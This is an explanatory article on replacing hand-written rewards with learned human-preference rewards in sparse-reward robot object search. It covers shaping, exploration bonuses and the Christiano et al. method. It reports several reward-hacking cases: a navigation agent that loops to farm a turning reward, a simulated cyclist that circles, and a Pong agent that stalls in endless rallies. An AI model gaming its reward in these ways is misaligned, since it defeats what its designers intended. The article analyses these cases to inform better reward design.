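# Human preference feedback in place of a written reward for sparse-reward reinforcement learning

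## Rewards, object search and human feedback: the background

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that rates how things are going, and adjusts itself to collect more. Usually a programmer writes the rule that produces the number, but researchers can instead learn the rule from people, for instance by showing them two short recordings of the program at work and asking which is better. To see why they would do this, suppose someone puts a robot in a house it has never been in and tells it to find a mug.

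OpenAI's tutorial *Part 1* gives the standard vocabulary, which fits this robot fairly well. The *agent* is the program that steers the robot. The *state* is the complete situation at one moment: every wall, door and mug, and the robot's own position. The agent receives only an *observation*, the part of the state that the camera and other sensors pick up. A search is hard largely because the mug is in the state but not in the observation. An *action* is one thing the robot can do next, such as rolling forward a quarter of a metre. The *policy* is the rule, now usually a neural network, that turns observations into a choice of action. An *episode* is one attempt, from the start until success or the step limit.

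The *reward function* assigns a number, rₜ, to what happened at step t. Adding these numbers up over an episode gives the *return*, usually with a discount:

return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 adds about 0.37 to the return if it comes at step 100 and about 0.13 if it comes at step 200. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest average return over many episodes.

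A programmer could write the mug robot's reward in at least two ways:

- Sparse: rₜ = 1 if the robot finds the mug at step t, and 0 otherwise.
- Dense: rₜ = the number of metres by which step t brought the robot closer to the mug, negative if it moved away.

If the mug is 12 metres away by the shortest walkable route and the robot stops 3 metres short of it, the dense reward adds up to 9 before discounting. The sparse reward is 0, the same as for a robot that never moved. The dense reward gives the agent credit for partial progress, which it needs early in learning, but computing that reward requires a source outside the agent to supply the mug's location. A simulator can supply it, but in a stranger's kitchen nobody can compute the dense reward until someone has found the mug.

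Ramrakhya, Batra and colleagues preferred a sparse reward in *PIRLNav*, a study of agents that search simulated houses, because it needs no tuning and has fewer unintended consequences. They also explained that people avoid sparse rewards because an agent trained from scratch earns 0 on nearly every attempt, and those zeros give no information about what to change.

A sparse reward is different from a reward that nobody can write down. The mug reward is clearly defined, because anyone can check whether the robot found the mug, but it is sparse because the answer is almost always no. Suppose the owner also wants the robot to search considerately, without blocking the hallway, entering a bedroom where someone is asleep, or going over the same room four times. She would recognise considerate searching if she saw it but would struggle to write a formula for it, so that part of the reward is poorly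 defined no matter how often it applies.

A task's reward can be sparse, poorly defined, or both. Winning at chess is a sparse but completely explicit reward, "walk gracefully" is vague but applies at every step, and the considerate mug search has both problems. The two problems have different remedies. When the reward is poorly defined, the agent lacks a statement of what to achieve, and people's judgements might supply one. When the reward is clear but rare, the agent already has that statement but lacks a way of getting to the mug, and it is much less obvious that judgements would help it find one.

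### How researchers run object search

Researchers call the task ObjectGoal navigation, or ObjectNav. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) distinguished it from travelling to given coordinates and travelling to a given type of room. An agent looking for an object needs prior knowledge, such as what a refrigerator looks like and which room is likely to contain one. Laboratories then interpreted the task inconsistently, so a working group drew up common rules, published in *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020).

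The robot in these tests is nearly always simulated, and the houses are 3D scans of real buildings. The agent gets a colour image, usually a depth image (the distance to whatever is in each part of the view), and a reading of its position and heading relative to where it started. It gets no map. In the 2020 version of the Habitat Challenge, a yearly contest named after the simulator it runs on, the simulated robot stood 0.88 metres high and its depth camera reached 6 metres. It had six actions:

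- move forward 0.25 metres
- turn left or turn right by 30 degrees
- look up or look down by 30 degrees
- stop

Ramrakhya and colleagues allowed 500 steps per episode, enough to travel 125 metres without turning. But the robot has to turn constantly, and one full look around a room takes 12 steps. The organisers of the 2020 challenge excluded episodes in which the robot could travel almost straight to its target, and they used different buildings for training and testing.

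Earlier versions of the simulator let a robot that hit a wall slide along it, as characters do in video games. Trained agents exploited this to follow routes on which a real robot would have stopped at the first contact, so the organisers turned sliding off.

Under the rules of Batra and colleagues, the robot succeeds only if it chooses the stop action within about 1 metre of the object's surface, at a spot where it can physically stand, with the object in view. Some versions also accept a spot from which the robot could see the object by turning its camera. The stop action comes from Anderson and colleagues, who objected to tests that ended an episode as soon as the agent came near the goal, because they thought an agent that stumbles on the goal without recognising it has not done the task. Requiring the stop action also makes the reward sparser, since a robot that passes the mug without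 stopping earns nothing. An untrained agent that picks among the six actions at random will choose stop at its sixth action on average, when it can have moved at most 1.25 metres.

The mug is a harder target than most of the objects in these tests. The 2020 Habitat list had 21 categories, mostly furniture and fixtures such as sofas, sinks and bathtubs, and the 2022 contest cut it to six. *RoboTHOR*, a rival contest set in artist-designed apartments that contain mugs, tends towards smaller targets, and *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) lists 13 of them. *Memory Over Maps* (2026) describes a newer test with up to 379 categories. A sofa is visible from across a room and a mug often is not, so success rates for furniture probably overstate how well a robot would find mugs.

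Two measures dominate. *Success rate* is the share of episodes that end in success. *Success weighted by path length*, or SPL, also takes account of how far the robot walked:

SPL = the average over all episodes of S × ℓ / max(p, ℓ)

S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓ is the length of the shortest route from the start to the nearest object of the right kind, and p is the distance the robot covered. If the mug was 8 metres away and the robot walked 20 metres before stopping beside it, the episode scores 0.4. Anderson and colleagues gave examples in which an agent has an SPL of 0.5 if it succeeds half the time by perfect routes, or if it always succeeds but walks twice as far as necessary. An agent that succeeds half the time and walks twice as far as necessary gets 0.25. They expected 0.5 to be a good score in an unfamiliar building, which makes sense because finding the shortest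 route usually requires knowing where the object is.

Batra and colleagues themselves list several faults in SPL. A robot that crosses 30 metres of house and stops just outside the limit scores zero, the same as one that never moves. SPL does not penalize turning on the spot. A robot that starts beside one chair and stops at another across the house has succeeded but scores badly. The same detour also lowers the score less on a long route than on a short one, so scores from different sets of houses are not comparable.

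*CSG-Nav* (2026) and *Hierarchical Fast-Slow ReAct Agent for Zero-Shot Object-Goal Navigation* (2026) still follow these rules and use the same two measures, on the same two collections of scanned buildings. Matterport3D has 21 object categories and large buildings, often with several floors. Habitat-Matterport 3D, or HM3D, has six categories. Scores depend heavily on the collection. *SkillNav* (2026), a method that involves no training on the task, succeeded in 75.9% of episodes on the second version of HM3D, with an SPL of 43.2 (papers usually multiply SPL by 100), but in only 48.3% on Matterport3D, with an SPL of 25.5. *GLAM* (2026) reached a success rate of 86.89% and an SPL of 48.35 on HM3D, but it used only half of the benchmark, so its figures cannot be compared directly with results on the whole. Ramrakhya and colleagues report that people steering the simulated robot succeeded in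 88.9% of Matterport3D episodes.

Training an agent on the sparse reward in effect trains it on the success rate. Neither measure accounts for the owner's wish that the robot be considerate, so a robot could rank first on both and still barge into the bedroom.

### What people can tell a learning agent

People can help a learning agent in several ways, which require different things from the person. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) surveys the field, including less common forms of help such as recordings of where a person looks. Four forms matter for the mug robot.

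For a *comparison*, a person watches two short clips of the robot's behaviour and picks the better one. For example, the robot might check along the kitchen counter in one clip and circle an empty bathroom in the other. The person doesn't need to know how to drive a robot or score behaviour on a scale. However, each answer gives only one choice between two options, and the person has to watch both clips to make it. Zhang and colleagues note that this can take more time and thought per answer than rating a single action.

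A *score* is a rating of what the agent has just done, typically given by pressing a button for good or bad. The designer has to decide what the number means. Some methods treat it as the reward itself. In one experiment from 2011, the trainer gave +0.5 or −0.5, and silence counted as 0. Other methods treat it as a judgement of where the action will lead, or of whether it improves on the agent's usual behaviour. Trainers also differ in how they score. Some mostly praise, others mostly punish, and some stop rewarding a good action once the agent does it regularly. The 2011 method learned useful behaviour from consistent trainers and worse behaviour from inconsistent ones. Trainers therefore need to score consistently over a whole session, which is hard when they are watching a robot move around a house.

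In a *demonstration*, a person does the task, usually by driving the robot, and the agent learns to imitate the recorded action at every step. The person must be able to do the task with the robot's body, which rules out many robots with unfamiliar limbs. Searching for an object such as a mug doesn't have this problem, and people have recorded tens of thousands of searches in simulated houses. Demonstrations can also limit the agent to the skill of the person who gave them. Zhang and colleagues compare giving feedback instead to coaching a sport, since a coach can improve athletes without being able to match them. They cite a case in which agents trained on people's scores outperformed those people.

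In an *intervention*, a person watching the robot blocks an action that would end in disaster, such as rolling off the top of the stairs. The agent can learn from the block as it would from a bad score. The person gives little feedback in total but has to pay attention the whole time, because a late block is useless. Interventions suit training in which some mistakes are too serious to allow even once.

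People can give comparisons, scores and vetoes only in response to something the robot has done or is about to do. If the robot has never entered the kitchen, nobody can praise it for looking on the counter, but a demonstration can take it straight to the counter.

In the early 2010s, several groups developed ways to train policies on preferences instead of numerical rewards. By 2012, some were learning the policy directly from people's choices, while others first learned a model that predicts the choices. Later in the decade, researchers recovered a reward function from them. These methods dealt mostly with small problems. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues combined the idea with deep neural networks and applied it to video games and simulated robots. OpenAI then applied the approach to language models, first for continuing and summarising text and later for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, which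 is how most people who have heard of reinforcement learning from human feedback know it. Language models had a large advantage over an untrained robot in an unfamiliar house because they could already write fluent text, so people had sensible alternatives to choose between from the start.

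## Why a written reward fails in these tasks

The robot may learn nothing from the sparse reward for finding the mug, and it can learn the wrong behavior from the dense reward for getting closer. Neither reward covers what the owner wants but can't put into a formula.

### When every attempt earns zero

Many agents learn by some version of the *policy gradient*. The agent runs a batch of episodes, and the training program then changes the weights of the policy network, θ, in the direction

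∇J(θ) = average over episodes of [ R × Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | oₜ) ]

R is the episode's return, and π_θ(aₜ | oₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action aₜ after the observation oₜ. The term ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | oₜ) is the change in the weights that would make that action more likely. Each episode therefore pushes the policy towards repeating its actions, with a strength proportional to R. If the robot fails in every episode of the batch, every R is 0 and so is the whole expression. The weights don't change, so the policy is no more likely to succeed in the next batch. Many programs subtract the batch's average return from R so that below-average episodes make their actions less likely, but this difference is also 0 when all the returns are equal.

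Most designers add a small penalty for each step to encourage short routes, which makes the update non-zero but not useful. At −0.01 per step, a robot that never finds the mug loses 5 by searching for all 500 steps and 0.01 by stopping at once, so the update favours giving up. *On-policy Object Goal Navigation with Exploration Bonuses* (Maia, 2023), a master's thesis on object search in the RoboTHOR apartments, shows what looks like an example. An agent with a success reward of 10 and the same penalty had to find an apple, and it ended the episode where it had started. Maia attributes this to the agent not having learned to find apples. The penalty may be why it gave up so quickly.

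How long an untrained agent takes to reach its first success depends on the consequences of a mistake. If success requires 20 correct choices in a row, each among three options, and one wrong choice ends the attempt, an agent choosing at random would succeed about once in 3²⁰ attempts, or about 3.5 billion. At one attempt per second, that takes 110 years.

Now suppose the mug is at the far end of a corridor of n cells, and the robot steps forwards or backwards at random. A step backwards takes only one step forwards to undo. The robot needs about n² steps on average to reach the mug, which is 400 for 20 cells.

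A house is much more like the corridor, because a robot that enters the wrong room can leave it. If the mug is 12 metres away, the robot has to make 48 moves of 0.25 metres, which takes 48², or 2,304, random steps on average. That is more than four times the usual limit of 500, although about 6% of attempts would get there in time. A real house takes longer because most random actions turn or tilt the camera, and the robot has to get through doorways, but success is still possible. The robot can't undo the stop action, however, and if it acts at random, it has only about a 1 in 9,000 chance of getting through 50 actions without choosing it.

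Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, studied the unforgiving kind of task in a toy problem called the blind cliff walk. At each of N positions, one action moves the agent forward and the other drops it off the cliff, back to the start. The only reward is at the end, so a random agent needs on the order of 2ᴺ steps to reach it once, about a million for N = 20 and a trillion for N = 40. Salimans and Chen then started the agent one position from the end, where a single correct action earns the reward, and moved the start back each time the agent learned to reach the end. The total number of steps then grows with N², because the agent needs about N steps to learn each of N positions. They measured both growth rates over 20 runs with a standard policy-gradient method.

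Salimans and Chen used the same method on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. To get the first key, the player has to climb down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. They recorded one game, scoring 71,500, with a tool that let them rewind the game when they made a mistake. They started the agent near the end of the recording, and moved the start earlier whenever at least 20% of its parallel attempts matched the recorded score. After about 50 billion frames of play, the agent scored 74,500. The method worked much less well on two other games, *Gravitar* and *Pitfall*.

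Similarly, the mug robot can start beside the mug, then start from further away. This needs no reward beyond the sparse one, but whoever sets up the training has to know where the mug is.

### Distance rewards and the map behind them

A reward for getting closer also depends on knowing where the mug is, and straight-line distance isn't enough. Suppose the mug is one metre away behind a wall, and the door is six metres down the hall. Every step towards the door increases the straight-line distance to the mug, so the robot loses reward for going the right way. In the short run, it gets the most reward by standing against the wall. Researchers therefore use the length of the shortest walkable route, which a simulator calculates from a complete floor plan.

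Ye and Yang (2021), in *Efficient Robotic Object Search Via HIEM*, object that this assumes full knowledge of the building, and that collecting it for real homes is expensive and sometimes impractical. They also discuss a reward that needs no map, based on how large the target appears in the camera image. But this reward gives no signal while the target is out of view, which for a mug is most of the search.

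Even with a perfect map, the distance reward measures the robot against a route it had no way of knowing. Suppose the robot is looking for a mug, with the kitchen on its left and the study on its right. A sensible robot tries the kitchen first, and if the mug is in the study, it loses reward for a good decision. An agent that trains many times in the same buildings can avoid this loss by memorising where things are, but that doesn't help it in a new building.

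Maia trained the contest's standard agent for 10 million steps with the distance reward and then again without it. With the reward, the agent found televisions and house plants in over 90% of training episodes and almost never found anything else. In unfamiliar apartments it succeeded in 12.3% of episodes, against 14.7% for the agent trained without the reward. For mugs the figures were 4.7% and 6.0%. However, in the 40% of episodes with the longest routes, the agent trained with the distance reward did better, succeeding in 6.1% against 2.5%. The margins are small, but it makes sense that the distance reward helped on long routes, where the robot is least likely to succeed by luck.

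Other results are also mixed. Maia reports that Maksymets and colleagues found that, in scanned buildings, an agent with only the sparse reward failed to learn, while a distance reward made the agent overfit to its training episodes. *Role of reward shaping in object-goal navigation* (2022) found that a distance-based reward raised the success rate of several agents, especially on long routes, but also made their paths longer. A distance reward also requires a floor plan.

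### What designers write, and what agents do with it

Designers usually build a written reward from several terms. *Learning Object-conditioned Exploration using Distributed Soft Actor Critic* (2020) used four, including a penalty for collisions. *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectGoal Navigation* (Ye, Batra and colleagues, 2021) left out the distance term and rewarded the agent for exploring new areas.

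| | Success | Each step | Each metre closer | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning Object-conditioned Exploration using Distributed Soft Actor Critic* | 1 | −0.01 | 0.1 | −0.05 for a collision |
| RoboTHOR baseline, as Maia trained it | 10 | −0.01 | 1 | none |
| Ye and colleagues | 2.5 | −0.0001 | none | up to 0.25 a step for being in a little-visited area |

The weights imply very different judgments about how much searching is worthwhile to find the mug. The total penalty for 500 steps is five times the success reward in the top row, half of it in the middle row and 2% of it in the bottom row. The designer can't tell from the task itself which weight is right.

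When a reward has several terms, an agent can also collect one and neglect the rest. *OVRL-v2* (Yadav, Majumdar and colleagues, 2023) reports an agent that did this in simulated houses. The agent had to reach the spot where a given photograph was taken and stop there, facing the goal. The reward, which came from earlier work, included a term for turning towards the goal that applied only within one metre of it. Turning away lowered the reward only inside that circle, so the agent learned to enter, turn towards the goal, leave, turn round outside and come back in, without ever ending the episode. The term measures angles in radians, so a half-turn towards the goal earns about 3.1. Before discounting, four such turns earn more than the one-time reward of 10 for stopping correctly.

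Yadav and colleagues suspect that earlier users missed the loophole because an agent finds it only after enough training. They closed it by setting the angle to 180 degrees whenever the agent is outside the circle, so that leaving cancels whatever the agent gained inside. In a comparison on one network, SPL rose from 27.9 to 33.5 but the success rate barely moved, from 60.6% to 59.9%, so the success rate alone would not have revealed the problem.

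This was already happening in 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects many cases of reward hacking, says experienced developers expect exploitable loopholes in most reward functions, and recommends distrusting a new one even after extensive testing.

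### Extra rewards that cancel out

There is a way to add guidance without opening loopholes of this kind. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start from a function Φ (phi), the *potential*, which gives every state a number. The programmer would normally make it higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the program adds to the ordinary reward

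F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The theorem states that the policies that were best under the ordinary reward are still the best ones after the addition, and that no others become best. Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse. If a programmer adds a reward for transitions that doesn't have this form, it can change which policy is best, unless the programmer knows something more about the environment. (Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is harmless.)

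To see why, add up the extra rewards over an episode of T steps, with the usual discounting:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials between the first and last states cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The potential also has to be zero in every state that ends an episode, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. Then only −Φ(s₀) remains. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so the added rewards change every policy's return by the same amount.

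For the mug robot, let Φ be minus the walking distance to the mug in metres, with γ at 0.99 and the robot 12 metres away. A step of 0.25 metres towards the mug adds about 0.37, and a step away adds about −0.13. These additions guide the robot at each step, but over the whole episode they come to 12 whatever it does. If it stops 3 metres short, the final addition makes up the missing 3 metres. The plain metres-closer reward gave partial credit for such a failure, but with the potential, only the ordinary reward for finding the mug separates it from a success.

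A robot that stands still forever also collects 12, because it gets 0.12 at every step and the discounted sum is 0.12 / (1 − 0.99). *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that no policy can raise its total by looping, although single steps of a loop can earn positive amounts. It corrects the common misstatement that an agent gets no extra reward for going round a loop.

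The theorem concerns which policy is best, not how soon the agent finds it. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning without limit and steer exploration away from the useful parts of the environment. Klassen's lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give the ideal potential as the best return obtainable from each state. That potential would make learning easy, but a programmer who knew it would already have solved the task. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for several learning algorithms, adding F has the same effect as giving the agent Φ as its initial estimate of each state's value.

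So somebody has to make an informed guess about which situations are promising. Without a floor plan, a person watching through the robot's camera could still guess that a kitchen counter is a better place to look for a mug than a bathtub. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* proposes asking a language model for such guesses instead, but the pilot experiment ran without the extra rewards, so it doesn't show whether they speed up learning.

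Turning arbitrary advice into a potential is difficult. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that Harutyunyan and colleagues published a general conversion in 2015, but that Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that it can change which policy is best. They proposed shrinking the extra reward to zero during training, so that the agent finishes on the ordinary reward alone.

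### "Near" and "quietly"

All of this assumes that the ordinary reward is right. For "find the mug" it almost is, but the programmer still has to decide what counts as near. The contests' one-metre rule works only if somebody has labelled the objects in the building. Ye and Yang needed no position labels, and counted a search as successful once the target filled more than a set share of the camera image. But a sofa 2 metres wide and 0.8 metres high, seen from 4 metres away, fills about as much of the image as a mug at 28 centimetres, so the same threshold won't suit both. The owner presumably means something like "close enough to pick it up", which depends on the object and on the robot's arm.

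An approximate definition of "near" is good enough for programmers, but "quietly" is harder to define. A decibel limit measured by a microphone would be a start, but the owner minds a small noise outside the baby's room at night far more than a loud one in the kitchen at noon. She probably couldn't list all such cases in advance. *Learning Object-conditioned Exploration using Distributed Soft Actor Critic* gives a reward of −0.05 for a collision, which has the same weakness because a robot loses as much for brushing a door frame as for knocking over a vase. The paper deliberately gives no reward for behaviour that is hard to quantify, such as exploring efficiently. This avoids a bad formula but leaves the agent with no direct incentive to behave that way.

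### Exploring without human help

People's time is expensive, and one way to try to train an agent without it is a *novelty bonus*, an extra reward for reaching places or seeing things that are new to the agent. The simplest version counts visits and gives a smaller bonus each time the agent returns. Other versions train a network to predict something about what the agent sees and use its error as the bonus, because predictions tend to be poor in unfamiliar situations.

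Novelty bonuses help agents make progress. Salimans and Chen list two count-based methods that scored about 3,700 and 6,600 on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game where random play hardly ever scores. Both scores are far below the 74,500 that their own agent reached with the help of one recorded game.

Exploration bonuses have also helped in object search. Ye and colleagues divided the building into cubes 2.5 metres on a side and gave their agent a bonus that shrank as it spent more time in a cube and as the episode went on. The agent succeeded in 24.5% of test episodes in the 2020 Habitat Challenge, against 6.2% for a standard agent rewarded for approaching the target. It also had extra training tasks and better visual inputs, so the gain can't be credited to the bonus alone. Maia combined a bonus for covering new floor with a reward for first seeing the target and a distance reward from then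 on. In unfamiliar apartments, the average success rate across the twelve kinds of object was 27% with one version of the bonus and 32% with another, compared with 20% for the same network trained only on success and step rewards. For mugs, the two versions succeeded only 12% and 9% of the time.

But the exploration bonus can draw the agent away from the task. Maia first set its weight at 25, and the agent kept exploring indefinitely. In one version, covering the whole apartment would have earned 25 in total, compared with 10 for finding the object. He then cut the weight to 5. Ye and colleagues saw a milder form of this, with agents wandering near the target for some time before stopping. With their weights, walking straight through four new cubes at the start of an episode earns slightly more than the 2.5 for success.

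A novelty bonus also rewards all new places equally, so the robot gets as much for a new corner of the bathroom as for a new stretch of kitchen counter. The robot can learn that mugs are usually in kitchens only by finding some, and the bonus helps with that only by making it find them more often. The same bonus encourages the robot to enter a new bedroom where someone is asleep.

*Hindsight relabelling* lets the agent learn from failed episodes. If the robot was looking for a mug and stopped beside a sofa, the training program relabels the episode as a successful search for a sofa. When the goal is to reach given coordinates, every episode reaches some coordinates, so every failure can be relabelled as a success and the reward is no longer sparse.

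Finding objects from camera images fits this scheme less well. Ye and Yang discuss this problem for agents in which an upper layer sets intermediate goals for a lower one. Hindsight methods for such agents typically take the goals from the same space as the agent's states. In object search the state is an image, and the upper layer can hardly propose an image for the lower layer to reach. Relabelling by object type, as with the sofa, avoids that difficulty, but it requires a program that recognises what the robot has stopped beside. It also produces no mug examples if the robot never stops beside a mug. What the robot learned on its way to the sofa might help it move around the house, but it learned nothing about where people leave mugs. Relabelling doesn't help with "quietly" either, because the program can only relabel an episode with a goal it can check.

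### The two jobs of a reward

A reward defines the agent's goal, and during training it also has to guide the agent there. *Human Guided Exploration*, a later method based on people's comparisons, makes this distinction explicitly. Ye and colleagues gave their network two policies because the exploration bonus kept distracting the agent. One policy learned from the full reward, including the bonus, and steered the agent for most of the training. The other learned from the same experience but was rewarded only for success, and it took over for the last 25 million of about 125 million steps. In unfamiliar buildings, SPL rose from 7.6 to 9.8 while the success rate fell from 30.8% to 26.6%, a drop that Ye and colleagues attributed to less exploration. Switching a single policy to the success reward did worse than using two policies, with an SPL of 8.4 and a success rate of 23.1%.

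In object search, a programmer can often write the success check, at least in a simulator that tracks where the objects are. Human feedback may then be needed only to guide the robot towards the object, such as a mug, so mistakes in the feedback do less harm. If people wrongly favour the study over the kitchen, the robot wastes time in the study, but the success check still determines whether it has found the mug. When human judgements define the goal, as they would have to if the robot were meant to search quietly, the robot learns such mistakes as part of the task.

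## How comparisons are turned into a reward

The policy gradient needs a numerical reward for every step, but the mug robot's owner only picks the better of two clips. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a second neural network, the reward model, to predict people's choices. Its outputs then take the place of a written reward.

### The training loop

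Training repeats five steps:

1. The policy steers the agent, and the program records what the agent observes and does.
2. The program cuts clips of one to two seconds from the recordings and puts them into pairs, favouring pairs whose outcome is uncertain.
3. A person watches both clips and answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell".
4. The program adjusts the reward model to fit the answers collected so far.
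5. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the reward model's outputs.

The two clips generally start from different situations, although later work on house search has also compared moments within one episode. All five steps run at once, and the policy keeps training on the reward model's current predictions without waiting for the person.

The first comparisons show an agent moving at random. Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of their comparisons at this stage for simulated robots, and 500 for each video game. In the games, they also fitted the reward model to these comparisons before training the policy, because training on a meaningless reward may produce behavior that later training can't undo. They then requested comparisons less and less often. For the robots, the rate fell to half its initial value after 2 million steps and to a sixth after 10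 million.

The requests for human comparisons never stopped entirely, because the agent's behaviour keeps changing during training. Once the mug robot has learned to enter kitchens, it sees counters and cupboards that appeared in none of the early clips, so the reward model hasn't been trained on any comparisons involving them.

### From one answer to a number for every step

The reward model takes the observation and action at one step and outputs a predicted reward, r̂. Adding these up over a clip gives the clip's total, R. The program then converts the totals of clips A and B into a probability that a person will prefer A:

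P(A preferred) = exp(R_A) / [exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)] = 1 / [1 + exp(R_B − R_A)]

This is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for estimating scores from paired comparisons. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other.

Suppose the robot enters the kitchen in clip A and circles the hallway in clip B, and the model predicts total rewards of 1.2 for A and 0.2 for B. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a person prefers clip A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 73%.

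The program measures how badly the predictions fit the answers with the *cross-entropy loss*:

loss = −Σ [ μ_A · ln P(A preferred) + μ_B · ln P(B preferred) ]

The sum runs over all comparisons. If the person picked A, μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0, and the values are swapped if she picked B. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31 if she picks the kitchen clip and −ln 0.27 = 1.31 if she picks the hallway. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to reduce the total loss, and answers to which the model gave a low probability change the weights more. The update is proportional to 0.27 if she picks the kitchen, which widens the gap between the two totals, and to 0.73 if she picks the hallway, which narrows it.

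People sometimes press the wrong key, and under the plain formula this can produce a very large loss. If the kitchen clip scored 10 higher and the person chose the other one, the loss would be 10, enough to distort the fit. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random. This caps the predicted probability at 95%, so the same mistake produces a loss of about 3.

Each answer covers a whole clip, so the program has no direct evidence about which steps led to it. It raises the predicted reward of every step in the preferred clip by the same amount and lowers that of every step in the other. Suppose the preferred kitchen clip shows 10 steps of hallway, 5 of doorway and 10 of kitchen, and the other clip shows 25 steps of hallway. The hallway's predicted reward is raised 10 times and lowered 25 times, while the doorway's and the kitchen's are only raised. The doorway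 doesn't deserve this increase, but when a later clip of the robot going through a doorway into an empty bathroom loses, the program lowers the predicted reward for doorways without lowering it for kitchens. Credit therefore ends up with whatever keeps appearing in preferred clips. If two things always appear together, such as kitchens and bright windows, the program can't tell from the comparisons which one is preferred.

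The learned reward is dense even though people compare only a few clips. The reward model computes a reward from what the agent observes, so it scores every step, including the vast majority that no person has watched. If the owner prefers a few clips of the robot looking along counters, the robot also earns reward at counters she has never seen it approach. These rewards match her wishes better when the new scenes closely resemble the ones in the clips.

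Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward is sometimes easier to learn from than the true one, because the fitting gives positive reward to behaviour that is usually followed by high reward. For the mug robot, the steps leading up to finding a mug would share the credit. With 25-step clips, though, this reaches back at most 6.25 metres. Any credit further back has to come from people preferring some clips in which the robot has not yet found anything.

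### The missing zero

Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the reward. If the clips are the same length, adding 5 to the predicted reward of every step raises both totals equally and leaves every probability unchanged. The scale of the reward reflects only how consistently people choose. Doubling all the rewards in the kitchen example would raise the probability from 73% to 88%, which would fit people who choose more consistently. A value of 1.2 therefore doesn't correspond to a distance or a number of mugs. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards to have an average of zero and a fixed standard deviation, which was 1 for the robots and 0.05 for the games.

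Adding a constant to the learned reward at every step does not change how it ranks clips of equal length, so comparisons between such clips cannot determine the constant. This is harmless if every episode lasts equally long, because the constant adds the same amount to every policy's return. In object search, however, the robot can end the episode by stopping, so the constant can change which policy is best. With an average learned reward of +0.1 per step, the robot collects 50 by wandering for all 500 steps. If the same reward is shifted down to an average of −0.1, it does best to stop at once.

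Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing early endings from their tasks. When a simulated robot fell over, the episode continued with a penalty, and in the games the agent received no signal when it lost a life. They did this mainly because an ending reveals information about the task, and they wanted the agent to learn the task only from the comparisons.

The same formula covers ties, with μ_A and μ_B both set to 0.5. The loss is then smallest when the two totals are equal. A tie in the kitchen example would give a loss of 0.81, and fitting would push the totals together until the loss reached its minimum of 0.69. The program discards pairs marked "can't tell", because that answer reflects the rater's confusion and not the quality of the clips.

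### What the method achieved in 2017

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on eight simulated robot tasks, such as running or balancing a pole, and on seven Atari video games. They hid the game score. Contractors read a short description of each task, then answered each question in three to five seconds. Each experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

| Task | Comparisons by people | Outcome |
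|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Close to training on the written reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Better than the written reward in *Enduro*, no first level passed in *Qbert* |
| One-legged robot doing backflips | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Two-legged runner moving on one leg | 800 | Learned |
| Staying level with other cars in *Enduro* | about 1,300 | Learned, with lapses when the background changed |

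They also ran each standard task with a simulated teacher, a program that answers comparisons using a hidden written reward. People's answers were usually a little less useful than the program's. In most of the games, people's answers worked about as well as 40% fewer answers from the program. In the robot tasks, they ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, except for one four-legged robot that did better with people's answers. The contractors were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright, which helped it learn to walk.

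The work's best-known statistic is that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, counted in steps. In an Atari game, 5,500 comparisons of two 25-step clips cover at most 275,000 of the agent's 50 million steps, or about 0.55%. That is roughly 5 hours of video out of more than 900 hours of play. The percentage is a poor measure of how much help a task needs, because training the same agent ten times as long on the same answers would cut it to 0.055%. The number of comparisons is a better guide to the cost. Christiano and colleagues put the cost of 5,000 comparisons at about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

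In a test where a simulated teacher made all its comparisons at the start of training, the results were poor. In *Pong*, a table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it played very long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model had learned part of the goal from the early clips, but it got no corrections when the agent began to play in ways those clips didn't cover.

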